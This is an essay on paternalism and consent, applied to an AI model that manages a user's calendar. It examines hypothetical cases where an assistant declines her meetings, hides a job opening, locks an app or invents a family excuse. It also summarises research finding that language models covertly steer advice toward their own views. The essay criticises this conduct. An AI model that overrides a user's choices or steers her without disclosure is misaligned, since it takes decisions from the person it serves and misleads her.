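Suppose Maya replies that she meant to stay up until one because she gets no other time to herself, but the assistant still predicts that she would be better off asleep. Acting on that prediction against her stated wish could be paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good.

### Advice, an omission and a declined meeting

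The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a standard analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by omitting it, when all of these conditions hold:

- The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person has not consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

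Three things the assistant might do for Maya fit these conditions to different degrees.

| What the assistant does | Interferes with her autonomy | Lacks her consent | Is only for her good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises her to be asleep by midnight | No, she can ignore it | No, she asked for help | Yes |
| Leaves a job opening out of her email summary because the hours are long | Yes, if she has a claim to hear of it | Yes | Yes |
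| Declines her late meetings unasked | Yes | Yes, unless her first message covers it | Yes, if nothing else prompted it |

The job opening is the hardest case to classify. Dworkin treats withholding information as a clear interference when the person has a right to it. If a recruiter wrote to Maya and she asked for a summary of her inbox, she can expect to hear about the email. But if the assistant came across the opening while booking a restaurant, her claim is weaker. Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father interfered with anything. Two people who agree on what the assistant did could therefore disagree about whether it was paternalistic, because they disagree about what it owed Maya.

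The reason for the omission matters too. A summary with room for only five items might leave out the same email, and Maya would lose just as much, but nobody would have left it out for her own good. It is unclear whether an AI system has beliefs or motives in the ordinary sense, but Maya could still find out what the omission depended on by checking whether the assistant would have included the same job with shorter hours.

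Acting without someone's consent is also different from acting against their refusal. Maya may never learn that the assistant declined a meeting, and so may never object. In *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Jessica Begon recounts Daniel Groll's example of a doctor who fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery, and so operates before the patient wakes. The doctor acts paternalistically even if the patient would have chosen the operation. By the same reasoning, Maya's relief at a free evening would not settle whether the assistant should have asked first. Whether "make my life better" already counts as consent is a separate question.

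Some philosophers think paternalism doesn't require interference. Hausman gives the example of a student, Martha, who refuses to help Mary with a maths problem because Mary would learn more by solving it alone. Martha limits nobody's freedom, yet her refusal seems paternalistic. An assistant would do something similar if it refused to draft Maya's email to her manager because it thought she needed the practice.

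### Mistaken choices, mistaken means and mistaken ends

Almost everyone accepts some interference of this kind. John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to step onto a rotten bridge, with no time for a warning. A bystander may hold the person back, at least until they know about the danger. Joel Feinberg used such cases to defend soft paternalism, the view that we may protect people from the harmful results of choices that aren't really voluntary, but must respect voluntary ones. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop a person who knows about the bridge and wants to cross anyway. Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, defends laws that force people to do what is good for them. She starts with someone about to drink antifreeze in the belief that it is a sports drink. A soft paternalist would intervene there too, so the two views disagree only if the drinker knows it is antifreeze.

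Suppose Maya dictates a resignation letter at 12:40 a.m. and tells the assistant to send it. A soft paternalist would have the assistant ask whether she means to resign tonight, then send the letter if she says yes. A hard paternalist might have it hold the letter until morning whatever she says.

Feinberg lists several things that make a choice less voluntary, including coercion, ignorance of the facts, emotional disturbance, faulty reasoning and haste. Few choices are free of all of them, so an assistant looking for such defects would find one in nearly everything Maya does after midnight, and could use soft paternalism to justify constant interference. Richard Arneson adds that some people value being impetuous and would not want anyone to protect them from it. Critics also object that the theory can permit too little interference, because once a choice is voluntary enough, no amount of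 harm to the chooser justifies stopping it. Begon reports that both complaints arise because the theory depends so much on where a choice becomes voluntary enough, and nobody knows how to draw that line.

Dworkin also distinguishes between interfering with someone's means and interfering with their ends. If a man jumps from a window because he thinks he will float, he is mistaken about the facts. If he jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important, any mistake is about values. What Dworkin calls weak paternalism permits restraining only the first man, while strong paternalism may permit restraining both.

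Maya's case depends on why the assistant wants to cut her late evenings. It is correcting her means if it thinks the late evenings won't get her promoted, but replacing her end with its own if it has concluded that the promotion isn't worth having. The two can be hard to tell apart. If the assistant assumes that she wants the promotion for the money and steers her towards a better-paid job elsewhere, it may think it has improved her means. But if she wanted recognition from her colleagues, it has replaced her end without noticing.

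### Treating someone's judgement as inferior

Paternalism can seem wrong even when it does no harm, which Seana Shiffrin traces to the attitude behind it. In Begon's summary of Shiffrin's account, a paternalist replaces another person's judgement with their own, which they assume is better, on a matter that is legitimately the other person's to decide. Hiding someone's cigarettes without permission is paternalistic even if they have said they want to quit, because it expresses distrust of their will.

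Jonathan Quong defines paternalism more narrowly, as an attempt to benefit someone that rests on a negative view of their ability to manage the matter well, given the relevant information. He considers it presumptively wrong because it treats an adult as lacking the ability to pursue their own good. Telling Maya how her firm decides promotions implies nothing bad about her ability, since she may not have known. But hiding the job opening because the salary would tempt her into a bad decision implies that she can't judge the offer well even when she has the facts.

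Shiffrin thinks that discussing the matter openly avoids the insult. George Tsai disagrees, because someone can offer reasons so early or so insistently that they displace the other person's own thinking. If the assistant answers Maya's first message with nine arguments for changing jobs, she is still free to choose, but the assistant has done most of the deliberating for her.

Peter de Marneffe doubts that distrust is always insulting. A speed limit substitutes the government's judgement for drivers', but it implies only that drivers make the mistakes everyone makes. David Enoch adds that a belief supported by good evidence wrongs nobody. If Maya has broken her own bedtime on forty of the last fifty nights, the assistant may reasonably predict that she will break it again. On Enoch's view, the assistant would wrong her by treating that prediction as a reason to act against her decision.

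Groll's version of this point applies especially well to software. Groll distinguishes treating a competent person's will as authoritative from treating it as one consideration among others. A program might give Maya's wish a weight of 0.6 and its forecast of her health a weight of 0.4, add up the scores, and do what she asked because her wish scored higher. Groll would still call this paternalistic, because her decision should have excluded the program's contrary view of her good rather than outweighed it. The objection depends only on how the program uses what she said, so it applies whether or not a program can feel contempt.

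### The case for and against nudges

If commands and concealment are objectionable, an assistant might try nudges, a gentler approach proposed by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. A nudge changes how options are presented so that people predictably choose differently, without forbidding anything or significantly changing the incentives. For example, a cafeteria can put salad at eye level, or an employer can enrol staff in a pension scheme and let them leave by ticking a box. Thaler and Sunstein call this libertarian paternalism, since people keep all their options and the nudge serves goals they already have.

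The best argument for paternalistic influence is that some influence is unavoidable. Maya's morning summary has to begin with something, and whatever comes first will get more of her attention, so it might as well be Friday's dinner. Critics reply that paternalistic influence is still avoidable, because the assistant could list her day by time. That order would affect her too, but nobody would have chosen it to change what she does.

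Another objection is that people may not notice a nudge. A picture of eyes above an office coffee machine increased payments from workers who mostly hadn't seen it or connected it with paying. Openness helps with this, and it need not make a nudge ineffective. In a study of end-of-life care that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, a default was just as effective after people learned that it had been chosen for its usual effect. Many nudges also exploit weak reasoning, such as the tendency to stick with a default even when a better option is easy to take. And what suits most people can be bad for a few. Personalisation could reduce this problem if what the assistant knows about Maya is a better guide to her needs than an average is.

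In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2023), Enoch argues that even an open nudge detracts from autonomy. He divides autonomy into sovereignty, which is having the final say, and non-alienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments. A dieter who gives in to a dessert has sovereignty but acts against a commitment. If the dieter's son takes the dessert away, he protects that commitment but overrides the dieter's sovereignty.

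Suppose someone who keeps kosher but is sometimes tempted by bacon eats in a cafeteria whose owner puts the bacon out of easy view. The diner can still take it, and by not taking it lives as they want to, so both parts of autonomy seem intact. Enoch thinks the connection between them is missing, because the diner kept kosher partly thanks to the owner's arrangement and less because of their own decision. A skilled archer whose arrow hits the target by luck falls short in a similar way, because the hit didn't come from the archer's skill.

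On this view, every effective nudge reduces autonomy, though the loss may be trivial and the nudge may still be justified. Whether it wrongs anyone depends on what the parties owe each other. Waiting until after a good meal to raise the subject of holidays usually falls short of what partners owe each other. People have had little time to settle what an assistant owes its user. Enoch treats plain information differently because a person can reason with it. Telling a user "You have cancelled three dinners this month" would be information, while burying their video app in a folder would be a nudge. Enoch also assumes that nudges work, but acknowledges that this is controversial, citing a 2022 analysis by Maximilian Maier and colleagues that found no evidence for their effect after adjusting for publication bias.

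### What an informed Maya would want

A more ambitious defence of acting unasked appeals to what Maya would want if she were better informed. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Maya's informed preferences are a better guide to her good than what she happens to want now.
2. The assistant can work out what those preferences are.
3. An informed Maya would agree to the assistant declining her late meetings.
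4. If she would agree to a step when informed, taking it respects her authority over her life, much as her actual consent would.
5. The assistant may therefore decline the meetings.

The idea has some appeal. Dworkin mentions a public policy version, in which people who know they are prone to depression would agree in advance to brief interventions to prevent suicide. One clear weakness is that the assistant may mispredict Maya's preferences, as close relatives often do with each other. Philosophers have also questioned whether there is a single informed Maya to predict, and whether her agreement would matter.

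Connie Rosati made the first of these objections in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To compare two lives properly, an informed Maya would need to know what each is like from the inside. In one, she might be a senior partner who loves the work and seldom sees friends. In the other, she might have left for a quieter job. Each life would shape what she notices, enjoys and cares about, so a person who appreciates the first as someone living it would may be unable to appreciate the second in the same way. There may be no single standpoint from which anyone could appreciate both. And if someone could, she might be so different from Maya that it is unclear why Maya should accept her verdict.

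Peter Railton's version of the theory is based on what the informed self would want the actual, uninformed self to want. This keeps the advice suited to Maya as she is, but it still needs one informed adviser, so Rosati's objection still applies. A better reply is to require less information. Maya needs only a few facts about her firm to decide whether staying late on Tuesday will help her chances. The objection is much stronger when the assistant is choosing between careers than when it is choosing between ways to spend an evening.

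L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices that change the chooser, with becoming a parent as a central example. Someone who has never had a child can't fully know what it will be like, and having one may change what they value. If managing other people would make Maya care less about free evenings, her informed preferences before the promotion would differ from those after it, and more facts wouldn't settle which should guide the decision.

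Richard Pettigrew and others reply that people can still choose rationally by learning how similar choices turned out for others and giving some weight to both their present and their likely future values. The assistant could tell Maya what share of new managers at firms like hers wish they had stayed in their previous roles. Paul worries that someone who settles a major choice this way has replaced their own perspective with statistics about strangers. She suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. An assistant can ask Maya that question, but it can't answer it for her by prediction.

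Even a perfect prediction of what someone would agree to might not give the assistant permission. Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) sets out two worries about relying on hypothetical consent. The first is that people must actually exercise their power to give permission, just as a runner must actually win a race to get a medal. The second is that hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the justification. Suppose declining the meetings is permissible because an informed Maya would agree, and she would agree because she needs sleep and misses her friends. Those reasons then seem to justify declining the meetings by themselves.

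Enoch nevertheless defends hypothetical consent in part. It can matter as a sign that an act fits a person's deep commitments, and so protects non-alienation, but it can't provide sovereignty. An unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion can't exercise sovereignty, but the doctor can at least do what fits the patient's commitments. Maya is awake and has her phone, so she can decide for herself. If the assistant declines her meetings because she would have agreed, it may serve her commitments, but it takes the decision away from her. The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* also supports this distinction, since an act done without a person's consent can be paternalistic even if it doesn't conflict with their values.

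The informed-self argument therefore gives the assistant a better reason to inform Maya than to act on her behalf. When the assistant predicts what she would want if she knew how promotions work, it has a good reason to tell her how they work.

### When advice leans towards the model's own view

Advice looks like the safe option by Dworkin's conditions, because Maya can ignore it. That is less reassuring if she can't tell that the advice is pushing her in a particular direction. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six language models to see how often this happens. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. The researchers first made each model choose between two opposing answers, and treated its usual choice as its own position. In fresh conversations they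 then tried three kinds of request:

- **Advocacy:** the user asks for the best argument for one side.
- **Hypothetical:** the user has been asked the question, leans towards one side, and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice:** the user faces the decision personally, leans towards one side, and wants the same help.

Each request came in two versions, one for each side. Two other AI models scored every reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the signs so that positive numbers always meant support for the model's own position. Call the score $s_{+}$ when the user takes the model's side and $s_{-}$ when the user takes the other. The study's two coordinates are

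$$m = \frac{s_{+} + s_{-}}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{s_{+} - s_{-}}{2}$$

"Own influence", $m$, measures how far replies favour the model's position regardless of who is asking. "Ask influence", $d$, measures how far replies follow the user. A model that fully backs whichever side the user takes scores 4 and −4, so $m = 0$ and $d = 4$.

One question was about a passenger deciding whether to stand up while the plane was still taxiing. Claude Sonnet 5 favored staying seated. Its reply to a user inclined to stand scored 3.5, and its reply to a user inclined to sit scored 4. That gives an $m of 3.75 and a $d$ of 0.25, so the user's inclination made almost no difference. But the seatbelt sign was on, so the model had good reason to give both users the same advice. High own influence can come from sound advice as well as from bias, and the coordinates don't show which.

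All six models argued a side almost perfectly when asked to, with an average ask influence (how much they followed the user) of 3.87 and own influence (how much they favoured their own positions) near zero. In the hypothetical version, all six followed the user less and favoured their own positions more. In the advice version, ask influence fell by about another half point, while own influence stayed about the same. A model that can argue both sides on request may therefore still favour one when someone asks for help deciding.

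The models differed greatly in how they did this. The figures below come from the hypothetical version. The first three columns cover public policy, and the last covers all five topics.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies reaching no verdict | Replies criticising the user's side that stated the model's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
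| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

On policy questions, Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly went along with the user, which risks flattery, the opposite failure to paternalism. Grok often pressed its own position. Sonnet and Muse usually reached no conclusion, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. All six models pushed their own positions more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy.

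In the hypothetical version, 31% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, and 85% of those never stated a view as the model's own. This criticism was more common when the user disagreed with the model (46% of replies) than when they agreed (16%). About a quarter of the critical replies therefore attacked a position the model itself had chosen, so not all of the 85% were hidden disagreement. The measure also counts a blunt verdict as undisclosed if the model doesn't present it as an opinion. For example, Grok began every reply about cancelling student debt with "No." Readers would almost certainly see which side that favoured, though they might take it for a settled fact. Sonnet's replies on whether a small team should keep its code in one repository or several are closer to hidden disagreement. It offered to "pressure-test" either choice, and both replies ended up favouring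 a single repository.

Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the three models whose weights are public. A simple classifier reading Ministral's activity on policy questions identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, even though its replies mostly followed the user. When the researchers pushed that activity in the opposite direction, the hypothetical replies of Qwen and Ministral switched sides, while Muse's barely changed. The same push had almost no effect on any of the three models' advocacy. So, at least in Qwen and Ministral, the model's position seems to help produce the tilt in its replies, and the kind of request determines how much it shows.

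This is good evidence that models can steer people without telling them, but no human users took part, so it doesn't show how far people move. It also doesn't show that the steering is paternalistic, because Dworkin's third condition concerns the reason for an act. The study measured which way replies leaned, not whether training had shaped them for the user's good.

Maya's first message is also unlike anything in the experiment. Every user in the study leaned towards one of two answers in a single exchange, and each kind of request was built from one English template. Maya has named no options, and some of what she needs to know, such as the effect of short nights, is factual. But her next message might be, "I'm inclined to keep working late until spring. Help me think it through." That is very close to the study's advice version, and the reply could favour the model's own view of work and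 rest without making that clear. She could check by starting a new conversation, saying she is inclined to stop working late, and seeing whether the advice changes.

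## Consent to steps that have not been named

An act is paternalistic only if the person has not consented to it, and one could argue that Maya has consented to the assistant declining her late meetings. She asked it to make her life better, and, on this argument, anyone who asks for a result agrees to whatever it takes to bring that result about. Fewer late meetings would make her life better, so she has already agreed to lose them. Unlike the appeal to what an informed Maya would want, this argument relies on something she said.

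People often do consent to steps they haven't named. A passenger who asks a taxi driver for the airport has agreed to the streets on the way, and would soon tire of being asked about each turn. But the passenger and driver agree on where the airport is, and the passenger seldom cares about the route. Maya and her assistant have not agreed on what a better life is, and she cares a great deal about how she gets one.

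The argument also makes Maya's consent redundant. If she has agreed to whatever serves her, the assistant can treat her as having agreed to any step it concludes would be good for her. It could resign from her job in her name, provided she would be better off elsewhere. People can ordinarily refuse even things that would be good for them, as a patient does in refusing a treatment that would work, but on this reading of her message, Maya gave up that power by asking for help.

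### What it takes to authorise someone

Patients often ask for a result as well. They want to get better, and the doctor proposes steps that they could not have named. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, analyse a patient's informed consent as an autonomous authorisation, which has four conditions:

- The patient substantially understands the proposal.
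- Nobody else substantially controls the patient's decision.
- The patient acts intentionally.
- The patient authorises a professional to go ahead.

The last condition excludes mere compliance. A patient who goes along with a treatment because the doctor ordered it has submitted to it without authorising it. Authorising someone means lending them your own authority to act and taking on some responsibility for what they do with it. Faden and Beauchamp add that the person giving authority must understand that they are doing this. The authorisation can cover a single procedure or anything within general guidelines.

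Maya meant to send her message, and nobody made her do it. Whether she meets the other two conditions depends on what the message is supposed to authorise. It works well as permission to look through her calendar and suggest changes, but it probably fails as permission to decline meetings, because she had no idea that the assistant might decline anything and can hardly have meant to take responsibility for it.

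Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this kind of consent from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, Carol, a well-informed nineteen-year-old, decides to give a kidney to her twin sister in a state where nobody under twenty-one can legally consent to surgery. Carol has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Software can easily produce the opposite mismatch. Suppose Maya tapped "Allow" on a screen that listed both viewing and editing when she connected her calendar. The assistant can now decline her meetings, and its developer has a record of her permission, but she may not have authorised the assistant to decline anything.

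Some people understand consent as blanket permission. Faden and Beauchamp report a survey that asked Americans what "informed consent" meant. One of the most popular answers was that patients let the doctor do whatever is necessary or best, and 21% said they did not understand the term. Faden and Beauchamp reject these answers as a basis for defining consent, which seems right. But the answers suggest that a few people who write "make my life better" may intend to hand over everything, and an assistant can't identify them from the wording alone.

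### Consent attaches to a description

In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, Onora O'Neill (2001) argues more directly against inferring consent to the means from consent to the end. Consent, like belief or desire, is always directed at something under a description. You can want to meet the new head of sales without wanting to meet your old landlord, even if they turn out to be the same person. Similarly, people can consent to an act under one description without consenting to it under another that is equally accurate.

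O'Neill lists three things that consent does not automatically reach. Suppose Maya agrees to the proposal "Keep Tuesday evenings free".

| Consent does not carry over to | In Maya's case |
|---|---|
| What the proposal logically implies | She will miss anything that takes place only on Tuesday evenings, including the client review |
| What it causes | Her manager gives the next client to a colleague who was in the room |
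| More specific aspects of it | The assistant declines the review by writing that she has a family commitment |

One tap on "Decline" could do all of this. Maya agreed to the free evening, but she never considered the client or the invented family commitment. O'Neill uses medical examples. A patient may agree to a genetic test without grasping what a positive result would mean, and so has not consented to receiving the bad news. Maya's first message is much vaguer than "Keep Tuesday evenings free", so far more of what the assistant might do falls outside her consent.

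O'Neill thinks the idea of tacit consent stretches much too far, since it would treat people as accepting everything they fail to protest against. They may not have noticed or understood what was happening, or they may be too tired or too worried about the consequences to object. Maya could see last week's declined meeting in her calendar and did not object, but several of these reasons could easily apply to someone who gets home at nine and feels stuck.

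O'Neill's argument can seem too strong. No description is complete, so nobody has ever consented to every aspect of anything, including the taxi ride. O'Neill largely accepts this, saying that people consent in the required way to rather little, so consent can justify rather little. Giving people more detail won't help, because they already receive more information than they can absorb. An assistant that sent Maya a list of forty consequences of declining one meeting would be no closer to having her consent.

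Still, the passenger has no complaint about an unmentioned left turn, while Maya would have a serious one about the invented family commitment, because she would have wanted to know about it before agreeing. A description doesn't have to be complete for consent to count, but it has to include what matters to the person.

### The risks she would want to know about

British judges had to turn that idea into a workable rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who was pregnant and had diabetes, had told her doctor more than once that she was anxious about a vaginal delivery. Women in her situation had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders become stuck. The doctor's policy was not to mention this risk, because most women would then request a caesarean section, which the doctor thought was against their interests. The complication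 occurred and the baby was severely injured.

The UK Supreme Court found for Mrs Montgomery. It held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Many judges had previously measured disclosure by what responsible doctors usually did. The court said that doctors need medical skill to identify the risks, but not to decide whether the patient should hear about them.

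Probability alone doesn't determine whether a risk is material. The lower courts asked how Mrs Montgomery would have reacted to the very small risk of grave injury to the baby, and concluded that she would have gone ahead. The Supreme Court asked how she would have reacted to a one-in-ten risk of an obstetric emergency, and the doctor's own evidence was that Mrs Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean. Both risks belonged to the same delivery, so the answer depended on how the courts described the delivery, as we would expect from O'Neill's argument.

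By this test, the assistant should warn Maya that her manager may take a declined meeting as a sign that she has lost interest in promotion, because most people in her position would want to know that. A stranger suggesting the same change might be excused for not mentioning the promotion, but the assistant has a record of her saying last month that she wanted it by spring. Personalisation therefore adds to what the assistant should disclose.

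The judgment is also relevant to vague requests. Under earlier law, doctors had a clearer duty to answer specific questions than to volunteer information. The court called this a reversal of logic, because patients who know least about the risks can't ask about them and can only express a general anxiety. "I feel stuck" is that kind of remark. The court's reasoning therefore supports telling Maya more when her message is vague, contrary to the opening argument that vagueness is a reason to consult her less.

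The duty has limits. *Montgomery* requires a conversation the patient can follow, and neither a mass of technical detail nor a signature can replace it. Doctors may withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. But they may not use that exception to prevent a choice they consider unwise, so it would not cover an assistant that hid a job opening from Maya to stop her from applying.

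### Handing the decision over

People still don't have to decide everything for themselves. *Montgomery* lets patients decline to discuss risks if they make that wish clear. Faden and Beauchamp go further and accept that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make all the decisions about treatment. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* defends an arrangement in which competent patients appoint a doctor to decide for them. The arrangement is optional, so it is no objection that many patients wouldn't want it.

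The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports that bioethicists usually disapprove of giving a doctor carte blanche. According to the entry, waivers are easier to accept when the patient can take them back, as when a patient tells the doctor to "decide in my name unless I ask to resume" control. Some rights, such as the right to leave a clinical trial, may be impossible to give up even voluntarily.

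Maya could easily give an acceptable waiver. She might write, "I'm too tired to plan anything. Run my evenings until the end of the month, tell me every Sunday what you changed, and stop when I say so." This message would authorise the assistant to decline some meetings, although it doesn't name any either. Unlike "Make my life better", it makes clear that she is handing over decisions, which part of her life they concern and for how long, and that she can end the arrangement.

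Many people want something similar from their doctors. In a representative survey of 2,765 American adults in 2002, 96% wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask for their opinions. Yet 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor, and 44% would rather rely on the doctor's knowledge than look for information themselves.

Newer figures are similar, at least among seriously ill people. Engelberts, Rietjens and colleagues (2026), in *Participating in decision-making at the end of life*, surveyed 1,076 people in 11 countries who had cancer and a limited life expectancy. Of those who answered, 95% wanted to be involved in decisions about their care, while 44% preferred the doctors to make all of them. Even allowing for skipped questions, most people in the second group must also have been in the first. About 80% of the sample felt able to make the decisions they needed to most of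 the time, and this was only weakly related to the role they wanted, so feeling unable to choose does not fully explain why people preferred to leave decisions to doctors.

In interviews for *Patient experiences and decision-making priorities in early esophageal cancer*, 13 of 17 patients wanted to be involved in decisions, though often with the clinician leading. One wanted to hear the options and then leave the choice to the professional. Ten said statistics would not help them decide.

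*Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, gives two reasons not to treat these figures as permission to decide for Maya. First, people more often preferred a passive role when researchers asked about decisions in general than when they asked about a specific treatment. Maya's request is very general, so she might gladly leave "my evenings" to the assistant and still want to decide about Thursday's meeting herself. Second, patients whose actual role differed from the one they wanted had usually wanted more say.

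Deference also may not express a free preference. epocrates' *Patient preferences vary widely with clues by age and sex* (2026) summarises a survey of 6,098 people aged 50 and over in England. Having less education was more strongly associated with leaving decisions to doctors than any other factor the researchers measured. People with less education may trust expertise more, or they may be less used to being asked what they think. An assistant that treated all deference as permission to skip asking would give the second group even less say.

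Doctors can handle the mixture by separating the offer of a choice from the decision. In a well-known model of shared decision-making, the doctor first makes clear that there is a choice, then describes the options, and finally helps the patient decide based on what matters to them. The offer unsettles some patients, who at first decline to take part, and a patient left with the whole decision can feel abandoned. The doctor therefore helps throughout and doesn't treat a patient's first "you decide" as final.

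The assistant would first tell Maya that she might be able to change her late evenings. It would then compare leaving early on some days, asking her manager what the promotion depends on, and carrying on as she is until spring. She could still answer, "You choose," but she would know what she was leaving to the assistant.

### Four replies to Maya

People who agree that the patient should make the final decision still disagree about how much a doctor should contribute to it. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) traces the disagreement to different views of what a patient's values are like.

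| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's role |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | A guardian who promotes the patient's health and expects assent |
| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | An expert who supplies facts and carries out the patient's choice |
| Interpretive | Unclear or conflicting | A counsellor who helps the patient work out what they want |
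| Deliberative | Open to revision through discussion | A teacher or friend who also argues for some values over others |

They illustrate the models with a 43-year-old woman who has early breast cancer, has recently divorced and has just gone back to work. The four doctors have the same test results, but they differ over chemotherapy, whose benefit for her was then uncertain. The paternalistic doctor tells her that a few months of hardship are worth it. The informative doctor sets out the evidence and leaves the choice to her. The interpretive doctor suggests that she has too much else to cope with to spend months on a treatment that might not help, and asks whether she sees it that way. The deliberative doctor urges her to join a clinical trial, partly for the sake of future patients.

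Maya's message could receive four equally different answers. A paternalistic assistant would write:

> You're working too late and sleeping too little. I've declined Thursday's meeting, and your video app will now close at eleven. The first week may be hard, but you'll be glad of it.

An informative one would keep its opinions to itself:

> You work late four evenings a week, and this month you cancelled three dinners with friends. You could leave earlier on some days, ask your manager what the promotion depends on, look for another job, or change nothing. Leaving earlier would give you more time, but your manager may notice. I'll help you arrange whichever you choose.

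Under the interpretive model, the reply would try to make sense of what she has said and done:

> Last month you told me you wanted a promotion by spring. You also keep arranging dinners, though you end up cancelling them. It sounds as if you want to get ahead without losing your friends, but lately you've put work first every time. If so, keeping one evening a week free of work might suit you. Have I understood you?

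And a deliberative assistant would argue for something:

> I think you should keep Friday for your friends, even if it hurts you a little at work. You may get another chance at promotion, but your friends will stop asking if you turn them down often enough. If you think I'm undervaluing the job, what would the promotion give you that's worth these evenings?

Emanuel and Emanuel think that the paternalistic model suits emergencies, when there is no time to ask, but that doctors can no longer assume patients share their values. They object to the informative model mainly because people often don't know what they want. People also have desires about their own desires, and part of being autonomous is examining what they want and sometimes changing it. A list of options doesn't help with that. The informative reply to Maya is accurate and respectful, but it leaves her with the question she was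 already stuck on.

The interpretive model deals with this, but a doctor with little time or skill may present their own values as the patient's, and an overwhelmed patient may accept them. The third reply to Maya has the same weakness. "It sounds as if you want to get ahead without losing your friends" could be an insight or just the assistant's own view of a balanced life. The closing question lets her correct it, although a tired person may just say yes.

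Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model as the usual ideal. They argue that persuading someone is different from imposing on them, and that people expect a good doctor to recommend things and sometimes to challenge their priorities, as when a doctor urges a smoker to value health more. Critics reply that doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against everything else, and that patients come for treatment rather than moral discussion. Emanuel and Emanuel limit the model to values connected with the patient's illness and treatment, and note that patients often choose doctors whose values suit them.

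Neither safeguard works well for Maya. Her request has no equivalent of "health-related", so the assistant could try to persuade her about any part of her life. Although she can choose between assistants, she has little way of knowing what views a model holds about work and friendship, especially as its replies can favour a side without making this clear. The interpretive reply therefore seems the best starting point, partly because Emanuel and Emanuel recommend that approach for patients whose values conflict. If the assistant has a view, it can add it and present it openly as its own, as the deliberative reply does with "I think".

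### Acting in Maya's name

Only the paternalistic reply described steps the assistant had already taken. Doctors usually need patients to cooperate, at least by showing up, but an assistant connected to Maya's calendar can carry out its own advice without her doing anything.

Agency law covers people (agents) who act for others (principals), often under loose instructions. Under the usual rule, an agent has authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. That includes incidental steps, so someone asked to sell a friend's car may advertise it and show it to buyers without asking again. The law has generally treated software as a tool rather than an agent, but an AI assistant can still apply the same test.

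Unlike the opening argument, the test depends on what Maya wants done, not on what would be good for her. The assistant could be certain that she needs more sleep and still have no reason to think she wants it to decline her meetings. Evidence of what she wants has to come from her. If she approved the last three times the assistant moved a weekly catch-up with a colleague, it can reasonably believe she would approve a fourth. Her first message is much weaker evidence, because the only access it mentions is permission to see things.

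Whether a belief is reasonable should also depend on what happens if it is wrong. The table sorts some possible steps by how easily Maya could reverse them, what she might lose and who else they affect.

| Step | Can she undo it? | Possible cost to her | Effect on others | On her first message alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email to her manager and leave it unsent | Yes, by deleting it | A minute's reading | None | Go ahead |
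| Add a private reminder about Friday's dinner | Yes | Very little | None | Go ahead and tell her |
| Lock the video app at eleven | Yes, but tonight's free time is gone | Perhaps her only hour to herself | None | Ask |
| Rebook the three dinners | Partly, by cancelling again | Her friends' patience | Friends rearrange their plans | Ask |
| Decline Thursday's late meeting | Only partly, once people have seen it | Possibly the promotion | Colleagues do without her | Ask, and mention the promotion |
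| Send her resignation | Perhaps not | Her income and position | Her employer and team | Act only on a clear instruction |

Medicine treats small steps in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that routine blood tests don't legally require formal consent procedures, and that a busy nurse need not explain the remote risks of a clean needle. But forcing a blood test on someone who refuses is usually still wrong, however small the risk. The app lock takes little effort, affects nobody else and can be reversed in seconds, but the assistant still has no authority to set it if Maya has said that she means to stay up until one.

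A person's permission is also limited when a step affects other people. For Faden and Beauchamp, authorising someone means giving them the use of a right or control you have yourself. Maya can therefore let the assistant decide how she spends her own evenings, but not how her friends spend theirs. However broad her permission, it couldn't entitle the assistant to tell her colleagues about a family commitment she doesn't have, or to forward a friend's private message. Even when a step is harmless to others, they will reasonably assume it came from her, and she will have to answer for it.

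Small steps can also add up to a large change. Moving one meeting from six o'clock to the next morning is trivial and easy to reverse. If the assistant does this twice a week until spring, Maya will have become someone who is never in the office after six, a change to her career that she may never have considered. The assistant could have good reason to think she wanted each move without having any reason to think she wanted the result. It should describe the pattern to her while she can still easily stop it.

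### Where Maya is not a patient

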